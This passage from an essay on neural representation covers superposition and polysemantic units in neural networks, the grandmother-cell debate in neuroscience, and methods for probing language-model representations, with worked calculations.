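Olah used a counting argument to explain why sparsity matters. A group of *m* on-off units has 2ᵐ patterns. If *n* features can occur in any combination, there are 2ⁿ combinations and each needs its own pattern, so *n* can't exceed *m*. If the features never occur together, each needs only one pattern, so the units can represent up to 2ᵐ of them. He calls the first strategy composition and the second superposition. They compete because both draw on the same 2ᵐ patterns.

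Ten on-off units have 1,024 patterns, which can represent 10 freely combinable features or 1,024 mutually exclusive items. If at most three features are active at once, there are enough patterns for 18 features, and if at most two are active, there are enough for 44. These are upper limits, because a simple readout may not be able to tell the patterns apart. Units with graded activity have more patterns, but noise limits how many a readout can distinguish.

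According to Olah, people sometimes credit distributed representations with generalising to new combinations and with representing more items than there are units. The first advantage comes from composition and the second from superposition. For example, adding one unit for yellow to Thorpe's eight-unit code lets it represent every shape in yellow, which is composition. A network can have some of each advantage if only a few of its features are active at once, as in the toy models.

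### Polysemantic units

A polysemantic unit responds to several apparently unrelated features. Superposition is one explanation for such units, since a layer with more features than units can't give every feature its own unit. But polysemantic units can also occur without superposition. The layer with green at (0.6, 0.8) and square at (0.8, −0.6) is a rotated code of the kind that Olah set aside as trivial. Both of its units are polysemantic, even though it has only as many features as units.

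Whether such a rotation matters depends on the layer. If no nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, an engineer could rotate the activities and adjust the neighbouring weights to compensate, without changing the network's behaviour. The units are then no more natural than any other directions. A ReLU on each unit breaks this symmetry and can encourage features to line up with units. When Elhage and colleagues added ReLUs to the units of their toy model, some units came to represent a single feature and others several, and sharing increased as the features became sparser.

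Polysemantic units can also arise by accident. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that Lecomte and colleagues (2024) found them in networks with enough units to give each feature its own. Several features can start with strong random weights to the same unit, and training may not separate them. A calculation can also require units that mix features. Since *xy* = ((*x* + *y*)² − (*x* − *y*)²)/4, a network that multiplies two numbers might use units that respond to their sum and difference, so someone looking for separate units for *x* and *y* would find only polysemantic ones.

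For this reason the survey defines superposition by directions rather than units. Each feature's direction must overlap with that of at least one other feature, and a single decoder must recover the value of every feature to within a chosen error. To show that a layer holds more features than it has dimensions, a researcher must count the features that pass this test. Labelling units by the inputs that activate them most strongly is not enough to show this. The survey cites Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), who found that such inputs formed coherent groups about as often for random directions as for trained units.

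### Storing features and computing them

A network also has to compute new features from the ones it has stored. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to output the absolute value of each of many sparse features. A separate circuit for each feature would need two units, because |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). The trained networks computed the absolute values with fewer units than features by using the same units for several features. When a shared unit wrongly raised the output for some feature, another unit pushed that output below zero, and a final ReLU set it to zero.

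In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024), Adler and Shavit show that computing features generally takes far more resources than storing them. Their example network receives yes-or-no features, at most two of them active, and computes *N* ANDs, each of which is "yes" if both features in a certain pair are active. Storing the *N* answers takes a number of dimensions proportional to log *N*, if few answers are "yes" at once. But a network design that can compute the ANDs in any order needs on the order of *N* log *N* bits in its weights.

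The weights must specify which order to compute, and there are *N*! possible orders. Distinguishing them takes log₂ *N*! bits, or about 18.5 million bits for a million ANDs. At eight bits per weight, that is 2.3 million weights, which would fill a square matrix about 1,500 units wide, whereas log₂ of a million is only about 20. In general, the width of a network with a fixed number of layers must grow roughly with the square root of *N*. Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to this limit. The limit applies to designs that must be able to compute any such list, and a network built for one convenient list may need far fewer units.

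The constructed networks use overlapping codes. To compute the AND of features 3 and 6, both features might connect with weight 1 to units 4 and 10, which each have a bias of −1 and so become active only if both features are present. Another AND uses a different set of units, which may partly overlap with this one. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) looked only at the signs of the weights and found codes of this kind in small networks trained on logical formulas. They attribute the networks' failure on larger formulas to a lack of room for more codes.

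Training does not always find such a solution. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* recounts a dispute over networks that had to apply ReLU separately to 100 features with only 50 units. Braun and colleagues (2025) found that their network made smaller errors than one that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, and concluded that it was computing more functions than it had units. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) traced this advantage to an unintended mixing of features in the training target, and found that the advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) showed that, without the mixing, a network trained on squared error handled half the features and ignored the rest. Penalising large errors more heavily made it spread each feature over five to seven shared units. Whether a network learns to compute in superposition can therefore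 depend on how its training measures error.

### Features that form circles

Some features seem to need more than one direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels and colleagues found that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points around one circle and the months as points around another. They also found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

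A circle suits this task because adding days becomes a rotation. If the seven days are about 51 degrees apart, adding three days is a turn of about 154 degrees from any starting day. The circle lies in a plane that two directions at right angles could describe, but neither direction would mean much by itself. Engels and colleagues therefore allow a feature to have several dimensions and extend the superposition hypothesis to such features. The activity vector is still a sum, but some of its parts are points in a plane or a larger space. The survey mentions further evidence from 2026 that some quantities vary along curved paths in language models.

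Researchers disagree about what the circle represents. Engels and colleagues reported that the circular representations reflect a continuous notion of time, so that points between two days also have a meaning. *Spokes, not a Ring* (October 2026) disputes this. It tests how sensitive the model is to small changes in activity around the circle, and whether ordinary inputs ever produce activity between the days. It finds little evidence that the arcs between days represent anything, and concludes that the weekdays are seven separate "spokes".

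The weekdays could be seven mutually exclusive features, each with its own direction in a plane, much like the five features in the toy models' pentagon. This reading would fit the original hypothesis. Toy models can also produce circles without any continuous feature, and the survey reports that networks trained on correlated features may arrange their directions in clusters and cycles. But a list of seven directions would be incomplete without their order, because adding days by rotation works only if consecutive days are next to each other on the circle.

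The reply also makes the hypothesis harder to test. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that whether a representation is linear depends on what counts as a feature. A theorist could approximate any curve by assigning a separate direction to each of many points along it. The hypothesis therefore has content only if it restricts which properties count as features.

### What the view commits its holders to

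People who treat directions as a network's natural parts assume there is a fact about which features a layer has. Van Gelder's account of distribution does not require this assumption. The weights in the eight-weight memory did not by themselves determine which two pairs it had learned, and an activity vector can likewise be written as a sum of other vectors in infinitely many ways.

In the toy models, the researchers know what the features are because they chose them. For other networks, Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and preferred to define a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would represent with a unit of its own. This definition, which they describe as provisional, makes the facts about a small network depend on a hypothetical larger one.

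Sparsity offers another way to choose between descriptions. If a layer has a direction **g** for green and a direction **s** for square, a rival description with the directions **g** and **s** − **g** fits every activity vector equally well. But it has to describe a red square as **g** plus (**s** − **g**), which takes two features instead of one and includes green although nothing green is present. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) generalizes this argument. It assumes that only a few features are active in each input and that the features occur in varied enough combinations. Under these assumptions, any smaller set of directions that still reproduces every activity vector must use twice as many features for some input.

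This result makes the commitment more plausible, but it assumes that the activity vectors are sums of a few directions. Klindt and colleagues make a related assumption about the data, that hidden variables such as the presence of an elephant generate each image. In their theory, a network trained to classify the images recovers those variables up to a linear transformation. They admit that assuming such variables exist is somewhat controversial and compare it to believing in a Platonic reality. They argue that their theory also works on the more widely accepted view that features are properties that can be extracted from the data.

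On this view, a layer does not necessarily have every feature that can be read from it. Olah illustrates this with Thorpe's code, which has one unit for each of sixteen combinations of colour and shape. A linear probe can detect red by adding up the four units for red objects, but Olah denies that the code has a red feature because its features are the sixteen combinations.

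## The case for local codes

Few researchers now think the brain has anything like Thorpe's sixteen-unit code, with a separate unit for each familiar thing. In a blog post, *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, Jeffrey Bowers counts himself, Thorpe and the psychologist Mike Page among "a few oddballs" who argue their colleagues should take the idea seriously.

A "grandmother cell" is a neuron that responds only to one's grandmother. According to Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, Jerry Lettvin introduced the term in 1969, two years after Jerzy Konorski predicted "gnostic" neurons for complex stimuli such as faces and hands. Page and Bowers defend a weaker claim than the extreme version opponents often attack, in which exactly one cell represents each person and is silent for everyone else.

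### What makes a code local

*Connectionist modelling in psychology: A localist manifesto* (Page, 2000) defines a localist model as one that has local representations, whether or not it also has distributed ones. *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices and complementary learning* (Page, 2017) restates the definition. A model is localist for words, for example, if every word it knows has at least one unit that responds maximally to that word. The same model can represent words as patterns over letter units at an earlier stage.

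The phrase "at least one" allows redundancy. Forty units that all respond to the same face are forty copies of a local representation, and losing one does little harm. Page also allows a "unit" to be an assembly of cells. The cells would then have to be interchangeable, because otherwise the pattern within the assembly might be a distributed code.

The word "maximally" allows graded responses. Page's grandmother and great-aunt looked alike, so he would expect a cell for his great-aunt to respond fairly strongly to a picture of his grandmother, but not much to one of the wrestler Giant Haystacks.

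Bowers's 2009 definition, which Roy quotes, is stricter. Each unit stands for a single familiar thing and plays no direct part in representing others. The unit may still respond weakly to similar things, because in Bowers's view recognition happens only when its activity passes a threshold. If the great-aunt cell fires 30 spikes per second for the great-aunt and 15 for the grandmother, and the threshold is 25, its response to the grandmother never leads to recognition of the great-aunt. Redundancy and weak responses to other things therefore don't show that a code is distributed.

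### Cells that respond to one person

The best-known evidence comes from Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*. They studied eight people with epilepsy whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find out where their seizures began. Fine wires recorded activity in the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory.

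In a first session, each patient saw about 94 images of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, some of them chosen after an interview with the patient. In a second session, the researchers took the images that had produced a response and showed three to eight different pictures of the person, landmark, animal or object in each. The second sessions used about 89 images on average, and each image appeared six times, for one second each time.

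The researchers recorded 343 single neurons and 650 "multi-units", which are signals from several neurons that they could not separate. Of these 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, with activity more than five standard deviations above the baseline. On average, a responsive unit reacted to only 2.8% of the pictures.

Fifty-one of the 132 units responded to different pictures of the same individual, landmark, animal or object. A unit qualified if it separated those pictures from the rest better than it separated any of 99 randomly chosen groups of pictures. One neuron in the hippocampus fired for all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself and was nearly silent otherwise. Another fired for photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and the written words "Halle Berry". These share no simple visual property, so the cell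 seems to respond to the person rather than to an image. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* also reports that a decoder could use such cells to identify the person in a picture, but usually could not tell which picture of that person the patient was seeing.

The selectivity was imperfect, since eight of the 51 units responded to two individuals or to an individual and an object. Six of the eight were multi-units, so the responses may have come from different neurons, but two were single neurons. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that the Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. Ivanitskiy and colleagues take this as evidence that one neuron represents several concepts.

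A localist could reply that the cell responded to Kudrow because she reminded the patient of Aniston. Thoughts can drive these cells, as Cerf and colleagues showed in a 2010 experiment that Roy describes. Patients saw two superimposed images, and the firing of four of their neurons controlled whether one of the images became clearer or fainter. By concentrating on the target image, patients made it fully visible in 596 of 864 trials. But the response to Kudrow could equally mean that the cell represents both actresses, or something they have in common.

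### How many things does one cell respond to?

Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not claim that any cell coded for only one thing. Some units responded to two, and in half an hour the researchers could test only a tiny fraction of what a patient might recognise. Because they had so quickly found pictures that activated the cells, they also suspected that the cells might respond to other things.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a patient can recognise 10,000 things and each cell responds to exactly one of them. If 94 of these things appear at random, about 0.9% of cells should respond, or nine out of 993. The study found 132. Now suppose that each cell responds to 0.2% of the things, or 20 of them. The probability that a cell responds to at least one of the 94 is

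1 − 0.998⁹⁴ ≈ 0.17

This would give about 170 responsive units, much closer to the actual number. About nine in ten of them would respond to only one of the 94 images, so a cell that responds to 20 things would usually appear to respond to just one.

The calculation treats the images as a random sample, but the researchers chose famous people and things that mattered to the patients, and the brain may devote many more cells to these. Multi-units also raise the number of responses, because each combines signals from several neurons. Even so, *Grandmother Cells and Distributed Representations*, which argues for the advantages of grandmother cells, admits that "the hit rate for finding such cells seems too high".

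Published estimates use more careful versions of this reasoning. *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, Plaut and McClelland's 2010 reply to Bowers, cites an estimate by Waydo and colleagues that a cell in this region responds to between 0.2% and 1% of stimuli. It also cites *Sparse but not 'Grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe* (2008), by Quian Quiroga, Kreiman, Koch and Fried, which estimates that each familiar thing activates about 0.2% of the region's neurons, or 2 million of roughly 1 billion, and that each neuron may respond to between 50 and 150 things.

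Bowers suggested that these 50 to 150 stimuli might all be of the same person. Plaut and McClelland object that the estimate of 0.2% to 1% is for distinct stimuli. If a cell responded to just one thing and that thing made up 0.2% of all possible stimuli, there could be only 1/0.002 = 500 possible stimuli, which is far too few.

The estimates are evidence against cells that respond to only one thing. They are weaker evidence against the graded version, because they include every response above a criterion and don't show whether one of the 50 to 150 things always produces the strongest response.

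### A local code that looks distributed

Recordings from many cells are even harder to interpret. In 1996, Abbott, Rolls and Tovee analysed 14 face-selective neurons in the temporal cortex of monkeys. Information about which face a monkey saw grew almost in proportion to the number of cells they included, so the number of faces a decoder could distinguish grew exponentially. They concluded that the code was "truly distributed", because the number of faces that grandmother cells can represent grows only in proportion to the number of cells.

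Page tested this inference on a network he knew to be local. It had 110 units, one for each of 110 pictures of faces. Each picture was a list of 50 numbers. When a face appeared, each unit received an input of 2 minus the distance between that face and its own, plus noise. The units also inhibited each other, and the first to reach an activity of 1 identified the face. The network identified every picture correctly.

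He then applied the monkey researchers' measures to up to 14 of its units, always leaving out the unit that stood for the face being shown. Each additional unit supplied about 0.23 to 0.4 bits, compared with 0.35 to 0.5 bits per cell in the monkey data. The number of distinguishable faces again grew exponentially. By the same extrapolation, 100 such units could represent at least 150 million faces, even though each unit stood for just one face. The network also scored 0.85 on two measures of how widely activity is spread. Rolls and Treves regard values above about 0.6 on these measures as a sign of a "very distributed code".

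The units carry this information because their weak responses reflect similarity. A great-aunt cell, for example, helps a decoder distinguish a grandmother from a wrestler although it stands for neither. The same objection applies to *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons*, which analysed 721 neurons in 24 people and inferred that they encode image categories in a distributed way, partly from how many of them contribute to a decoder. But a neuron can contribute to a decoder without representing the category in Bowers's sense.

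Page's result also makes his own view hard to test. He thinks researchers could rule out local representations only by recording from most of the relevant cells while showing most of the familiar stimuli, which is probably unrealistic. His favourite positive evidence is a 1994 study by Sakai, Naya and Miyashita, who trained monkeys on pairs of visual patterns. Some cells responded best to the patterns the monkeys had learned, and less as the researchers altered those patterns. A local code predicts this, though the study doesn't show that each cell is reserved for one pattern or pair.

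A maximal response does not make a code local either. The four cells in the earlier population code respond maximally to movements at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, so each of these directions has its own cell, but the population vector adds up the activity of all four. Page therefore requires the most active unit's advantage over the others to be "detectable and functionally important". Whether it is depends on what the rest of the system does with the activity.

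### Tulips and toast

Plaut and McClelland think Bowers confuses the activity a stimulus evokes with the knowledge a network stores about it. Their example is a 1981 model by McClelland and Rumelhart with separate layers of units for letter strokes, letters and words. The word "time" activates several letter units, each of which also helps represent other words, so the letter layer is local for letters and distributed for words. But only the connections of the "time" unit store the knowledge that these letters form a word, so without that unit the model no longer treats "time" as a word.

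In this model, knowledge can be stored locally even when activity is distributed. Plaut and McClelland suggest that Bowers's claim is about how knowledge is stored, and that recordings of activity are only indirect evidence of this. They add that selectivity is hard to establish even for activity. In one study, a single neuron out of 850 responded strongly to one of 27 faces and weakly to another. It might have been responding to part of the face, or might also have responded to faces outside the set.

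They also separate two properties that Bowers had combined. Sparsity is the fraction of neurons that something activates, while "perplexity" is the degree to which one neuron responds to unrelated things. A cell in a rat's hippocampus can be part of a very sparse code and still fire in unrelated places in two similar environments. They argue that connectionism doesn't require dense codes, because learning determines how selective the units become. Learning tends to produce denser activity when similar inputs need similar outputs, and sparser activity in tasks such as recognising faces or words. Plaut and McClelland (2000), in *Stipulating Versus Discovering Representations*, had already criticised Page for choosing the meanings of units in advance instead of letting a network learn them.

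Their main objection is that localists haven't explained what counts as "one thing". A grandmother is an easy case, but Bowers can also recognise a piece of toast he has never seen before. He can't already have a cell for that piece. He might have one for toast in general, but there are many kinds of bread and many ways to toast it, and wherever the localist stops adding units, some distinction that occasionally matters will be lost. If the localist instead assigns a unit to every piece of toast Bowers has ever seen and lets these units recognise the next piece together, the knowledge that it is toast is spread over many units, and the code is no longer local.

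Bowers answered in 2010 that the theory covers only things a person can identify. McClelland needs a unit for a particular tulip only if he can tell it apart from other tulips. Otherwise, a general tulip unit can pass its threshold, and the flower's particular look might come from all the neurons active at different levels of his visual system.

This answers the worry that there are too few neurons to represent every object. It doesn't fully answer the question about toast, because someone who usually sees just "toast" may sometimes need to tell a burnt slice from a pale one. Bowers leaves such differences to a pattern over many neurons. Page's manifesto permits this, but it limits the local part of the theory to identifying familiar things. Max Coltheart raised a different objection in a comment on the blog post. Bowers calls a person's grandmother a "familiar category", but she is one individual,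 and Coltheart would not count a cell for a category as a grandmother cell.

Familiarity also matters for a 2017 study by Chang and Tsao, who recorded from face cells in monkeys. They found that a pattern of activity across about 200 neurons encoded human faces along 50 dimensions, and concluded that single cells do not encode individual faces. Bowers, Martin and Gale, in *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*, object to this kind of test because it uses unfamiliar stimuli. The monkeys did not know the faces, so no localist would have predicted single cells that encode them.

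If Bowers is right, a face should acquire dedicated cells as it becomes familiar. Valdez, Papesh and colleagues report results consistent with this in *Distributed representation of visual objects by single neurons in the human brain*. When patients had seen each object only a few times, many neurons in the medial temporal lobe helped represent it, whereas studies with more presentations had found more selective cells. But this comparison is across different studies, and learning could make a distributed code sparser without making it local.

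### Facts and definitions

Part of the dispute is verbal, because both sides can accept the same firing rates and describe them differently. If a cell fires at 30 spikes per second for one person and at 10 for each of fifty others, Plaut and McClelland can call the activity distributed, because one cell responds to many people and each person activates many cells. Bowers can say that the cell codes for one person if the weaker responses play no role in identifying the others.

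Their disagreement is factual if it is about whether other cells use those weaker responses, or whether someone who lost all the cells that respond best to one person would fail to recognise that person but still recognise everyone else. They also disagree about whether typical cells respond about equally strongly to many unrelated familiar things. The estimate of 50 to 150 things per cell gives Plaut and McClelland some support on this last question, but the recordings don't settle the first two.

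*Grandmother cells much ado about nothing* (2023) accepts that such cells exist and asks "so what?". Its hypothetical example is a machine that uses a network to choose a customer's food from body measurements such as weight and blood sugar. A unit in this network could be highly selective and still have almost no connection to the output. The unit's meaning would be easy to state, but the unit would explain very little about what the machine serves.

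### Selective units in artificial networks

Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network, present every input it has learned and remove any unit. They can therefore study both why units become selective and what those units do.

Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2014) proposed in *Neural Networks Learn Highly Selective Representations in Order to Overcome the Superposition Catastrophe* that units become selective when a network must keep several items active at once. Patterns that share units can then become ambiguous. In Thorpe's eight-unit code, for example, a red circle with a blue square activates the same units as a red square with a blue circle. Giving each item its own unit avoids this ambiguity.

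Bowers and his colleagues trained a recurrent network, in which activity feeds back into the same units, to hold several words at once. It learned units that responded selectively to single letters or words, and it learned more of these units when it had to hold more words. The researchers suggest that selective cells in the cortex arise partly for the same reason, since people also have to keep several things in mind.

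The result shows that selectivity can emerge without anyone building it in, which partly answers Plaut and McClelland's complaint about choosing representations in advance. But the result doesn't show that co-activation always requires local codes. In Ivanitskiy and colleagues' example, 50 features share 25 dimensions, and a simple readout still identifies any three that are active together. Sparse, overlapping patterns can therefore also avoid the ambiguity if there are enough units and few items are active.

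A second line of evidence comes from brain damage. In a double dissociation, one patient does badly on one task but much better on another, while a patient with a different injury shows the reverse. Neuropsychologists have often inferred from this pattern that each task depends on its own local part of the brain. Farah disputed this inference in 1994. She damaged three connectionist networks, which were supposed to be distributed, and produced selective deficits similar to those of patients.

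Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005) replied that Farah had assumed her networks were distributed throughout without checking what their units did. According to LibreTexts, they trained a network on a logic problem, worked out how local each of its 16 hidden units was, then made versions that each lacked one unit. Removing a more local unit caused a more severe and specific deficit. They concluded that a model can show a double dissociation only if some of its functions are localised.

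The experiment supports the warning that networks trained by connectionist methods may contain local units, but one network on one logic problem cannot establish the general conclusion. "Local" is also a matter of degree here, and a unit can have a specialised function without representing exactly one thing. In the 1986 word network, by contrast, removing a middle unit typically made the network slightly less reliable on several words.

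Results from larger networks are mixed. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, removed units from image classifiers and found that a unit's selectivity for one class was a poor guide to its importance for the task. But Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, found that removing a single unit could seriously reduce accuracy on particular classes while leaving overall accuracy almost unchanged. An average over all classes can therefore hide the class-specific damage that a localist would look for.

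Bowers's own group has found evidence against the simple view that image classifiers use local codes. *Are There Any 'Object Detectors' in the Hidden Layers of CNNs Trained to Identify Objects or Scenes?* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) reports that even the most selective hidden units missed many members of their preferred class or responded to many other things. None were nearly as selective as units in the recurrent word networks. In language models, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) reports a unit that was active almost only for French text. Removing it made the model worse at predicting French but had little effect on other languages. The paper also reports that early layers represent many features with sparse combinations of polysemantic units, so one model can have both kinds of code.

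### Stating what one unit means

To show that a code is local, a localist must be able to say what a unit's activity means without mentioning other units. The green unit in Thorpe's eight-unit code passes this test because its activity means that something green is present, whichever shape units are active. Unit A in the six-unit code fails the test for green because both green and red objects switch it on.

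A localist who says that A means "green or red" also has to show that the rest of the network treats green and red as one thing, because any unit's responses can be joined with "or", including those of a neuron that responds to 150 unrelated things. A cell that responds to the cast of *Friends* might count as local if other cells used it to identify the series, but not if they combined it with further cells to distinguish Aniston from Kudrow.

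Page's face network comes close to meeting this requirement. Units inhibit each other, so the other 109 affect which unit reaches an activity of 1 first, but once a unit has reached it, a later stage can identify the face from that unit alone. In the human recordings, researchers know a good deal about which pictures make the Aniston cell fire, but they don't know which cells receive its signals or whether those cells could identify Aniston from its signals alone.

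## How the answer depends on the decoder

If a single unit's activity must have a meaning of its own, the decoder can look only at that unit. Other tests let the decoder use more units. A linear readout can add up the activity of every unit, and mutual information allows any function of the whole pattern. Page's face network was local under the strictest test but looked distributed under measures that let a decoder combine several units. These results don't contradict each other, because the tests allow different decoders.

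### Reading "red" from the sixteen objects

With one object present, all four of Thorpe's codes carry 2 bits of information about colour, so the amount of information does not distinguish the sixteen-unit code from the four-unit code. The codes differ in which decoders can tell red objects from the rest.

| Decoder | Sixteen units | Eight units | Six units | Four units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit | No | Yes | No | No |
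| Linear readout | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Any function | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the four-unit code, the result for the linear readout depends on the numbering. Suppose that 0000 and 1111 are patterns for red objects, while 0011 and 1100 are patterns for objects of other colours. With weights *w*₁ to *w*₄, the weighted sums are:

- red: 0 and *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃ + *w*₄
- not red: *w*₃ + *w*₄ and *w*₁ + *w*₂

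Both pairs have the same total, so the red patterns cannot both be above the threshold while the other two are at or below it. A linear readout could not separate *wig* and *leg* from *weg* and *lig* for the same reason.

A linear readout can detect red in only about 5% of the possible numberings. There are 1,820 ways to choose four of the sixteen patterns for the red objects, and a linear readout can separate those four from the rest in 88 of them. In 24 of these, the four patterns share the same values in two digits. In the other 64, one pattern differs from each of the other three by a single digit.

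The sixteen-unit code has the opposite problem. A linear probe detects red even though the code has no unit for red, but it could also detect any other set of objects. Olah gives the example of a readout that switches on for black circles and white triangles but not for black triangles or white circles. All 1,820 sets of four objects are equally easy to detect, so we learn nothing specific about red from the probe's success.

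A linear readout of the eight-unit code can pick out 332 of these sets, or about 18%, including the four sets for the colours. The six-unit code allows the same 332, because a weighted sum can rank its colour patterns and shape patterns in any way that the eight-unit code allows. A linear readout's success with red is better evidence about how these two codes are organised, since it would fail on most arbitrary sets.

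If a local code is rotated, every linear readout can be preserved by rotating the readout weights to match, so linear decoding alone doesn't distinguish the two codes. Calling the original local and the rotated version distributed requires a reason to prefer the network's actual units to other axes. That reason could be the physical connections, or a ReLU that acts on each unit separately.

### The equal-information argument

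Researchers who study language models often train probes to predict a word's grammatical properties, such as whether it is a noun or a verb, from the model's activity vector for that word. People commonly describe this as measuring how much information the vectors contain about grammar. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) took that description literally and showed that it leads to an odd result.

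BERT is a language model whose vector for each word depends on the whole sentence. It computes these vectors from the sentence alone, so by a theorem called the data-processing inequality, they cannot contain more information about any property of the sentence than the sentence itself does. If no two words in different contexts ever receive exactly the same vector, they don't contain less either, because someone could in principle recover the sentence from them. In that case, BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the plain text does. The same would be true of an untrained network that gave every sentence different vectors.

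Training does change how easily a decoder can extract information. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* cites a 2016 study by Alain and Bengio, who found that linear classifiers could extract features such as the presence of a cat or a dog increasingly well from the deeper layers of image networks. A deeper layer cannot contain more information about the picture than the layer that feeds it, so the information must become easier to extract. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers need a formal definition of ease of extraction. Any such definition has to state which decoders count as easy.

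### How strong may a probe be?

If every layer retains complete information about the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from any layer. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how to tell whether a successful probe reflects the representation or has just learned the task itself. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an earlier language model. They also trained probes on a control task, which randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and keeps that tag in every sentence. A probe can learn this task only by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

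| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes identify the real tags almost equally well, but the large nonlinear probe does nearly as well on the random ones. Its high score on real tags is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. The comparison can also change the ranking of layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first layer (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise.

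Pimentel and colleagues reject the distinction between a probe that reads a representation and one that learns a task. If the aim is to estimate the mutual information between a representation and a linguistic property, a probe can only underestimate it, apart from sampling error, so the best probe is the most accurate one, however complex. They compared BERT's vectors with a control that keeps only each word's identity, and found more information about parts of speech in BERT's vectors for only five of eleven languages. They attribute this to the task, since the part of speech of most words is hardly ambiguous and context adds little.

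A different objection concerns the random tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that prompts the language model instead of training a separate classifier on its vectors. The method reached 74.48% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on real parts of speech, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison. Another test in the same paper had suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that a representation cannot encode a random task, so any success on the task must come from the probe. But the random tag depends on the word, and a language model's vectors contain plenty of information about which word they represent.

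Selectivity on a control task compares how easily a probe reads one property from a code with how easily it reads arbitrary ones, so it depends on both the probe and the code. In the sixteen-unit code, a linear probe would learn any random set of four objects as easily as the red ones, so its selectivity for red would be zero. In the eight-unit code, it would fail on most random sets. These results fit Olah's view of the two codes. The probe is linear in both cases, so the zero comes from the sixteen-unit code, which makes every set of objects equally accessible, and not from an overly powerful probe.

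*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) tries to measure directly how easily labels can be decoded from activity vectors. It replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors. The message must include both the rule for predicting the labels and corrections for its errors, so a rule that memorises thousands of arbitrary tags makes the message long. The paper tested this measure on the control tasks with a large nonlinear probe that Hewitt and Liang had found to have low selectivity. Using description length makes the choice of probe less critical, but the result still depends on which rules are short to describe.

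Control tasks remain in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents selectivity as a baseline for probes and says that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". High selectivity doesn't show this if "encodes" means more than "makes easier to read than random labels".

### Two features in one unit

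Decoders also differ in how well they recover a feature's value. In the opposite pair that the toy models learned, a single unit has the activity *h* = *f*₁ − *f*₂. Suppose each feature is independently on (1) with probability *p* and otherwise off (0). The activity is then 1 if only the first feature is on, −1 if only the second is on, and 0 if neither or both are.

A decoder's success on a feature can be scored by the share of the feature's variance that it explains:

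*R*² = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the feature)

A perfect decoder has an *R*² of 1, and one that always guesses the feature's average has an *R*² of 0. Each feature has the variance *v* = *p*(1 − *p*). The variance of *h* is 2*v*, and its covariance with *f*₁ is *v*. The best decoder of the form *a* + *bh* therefore has the slope *b* = *v*/(2*v*) = ½ and gives the estimate *p* + *h*/2. Its average squared error is *v*/2, so its *R*² is ½ however rare or common the features are. When only the second feature is on, the estimate of the first is ½ lower than when both are off, although the first is off in both cases.

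A decoder with a ReLU can ignore negative values. It estimates *f*₁ as ReLU(*h*) and *f*₂ as ReLU(−*h*), and it makes an error only when both features are on, which has a probability of *p*². Its score is

*R*² = 1 − *p*² / (*p*(1 − *p*)) = 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*)

| *p* | Best linear decoder | ReLU decoder | Best possible decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
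| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

As joint activity becomes rare, the ReLU decoder explains nearly all the variance. No decoder can do much better, because the unit's activity is 0 whether both features are on or both are off. But if *p* is above one third, the linear decoder is better. A researcher who used only a linear probe would find the features half missing. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, which works through this example, warns that a feature can be present even when its linear score is low.

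The result also depends on the decoder's task. If the task is to say whether the first feature is on, rather than to estimate its value with a small squared error, a linear readout with a threshold of 0.5 on *h* gives the same answers as the ReLU decoder. The ReLU helps here because it acts as a threshold.

### A definition with the decoder built in

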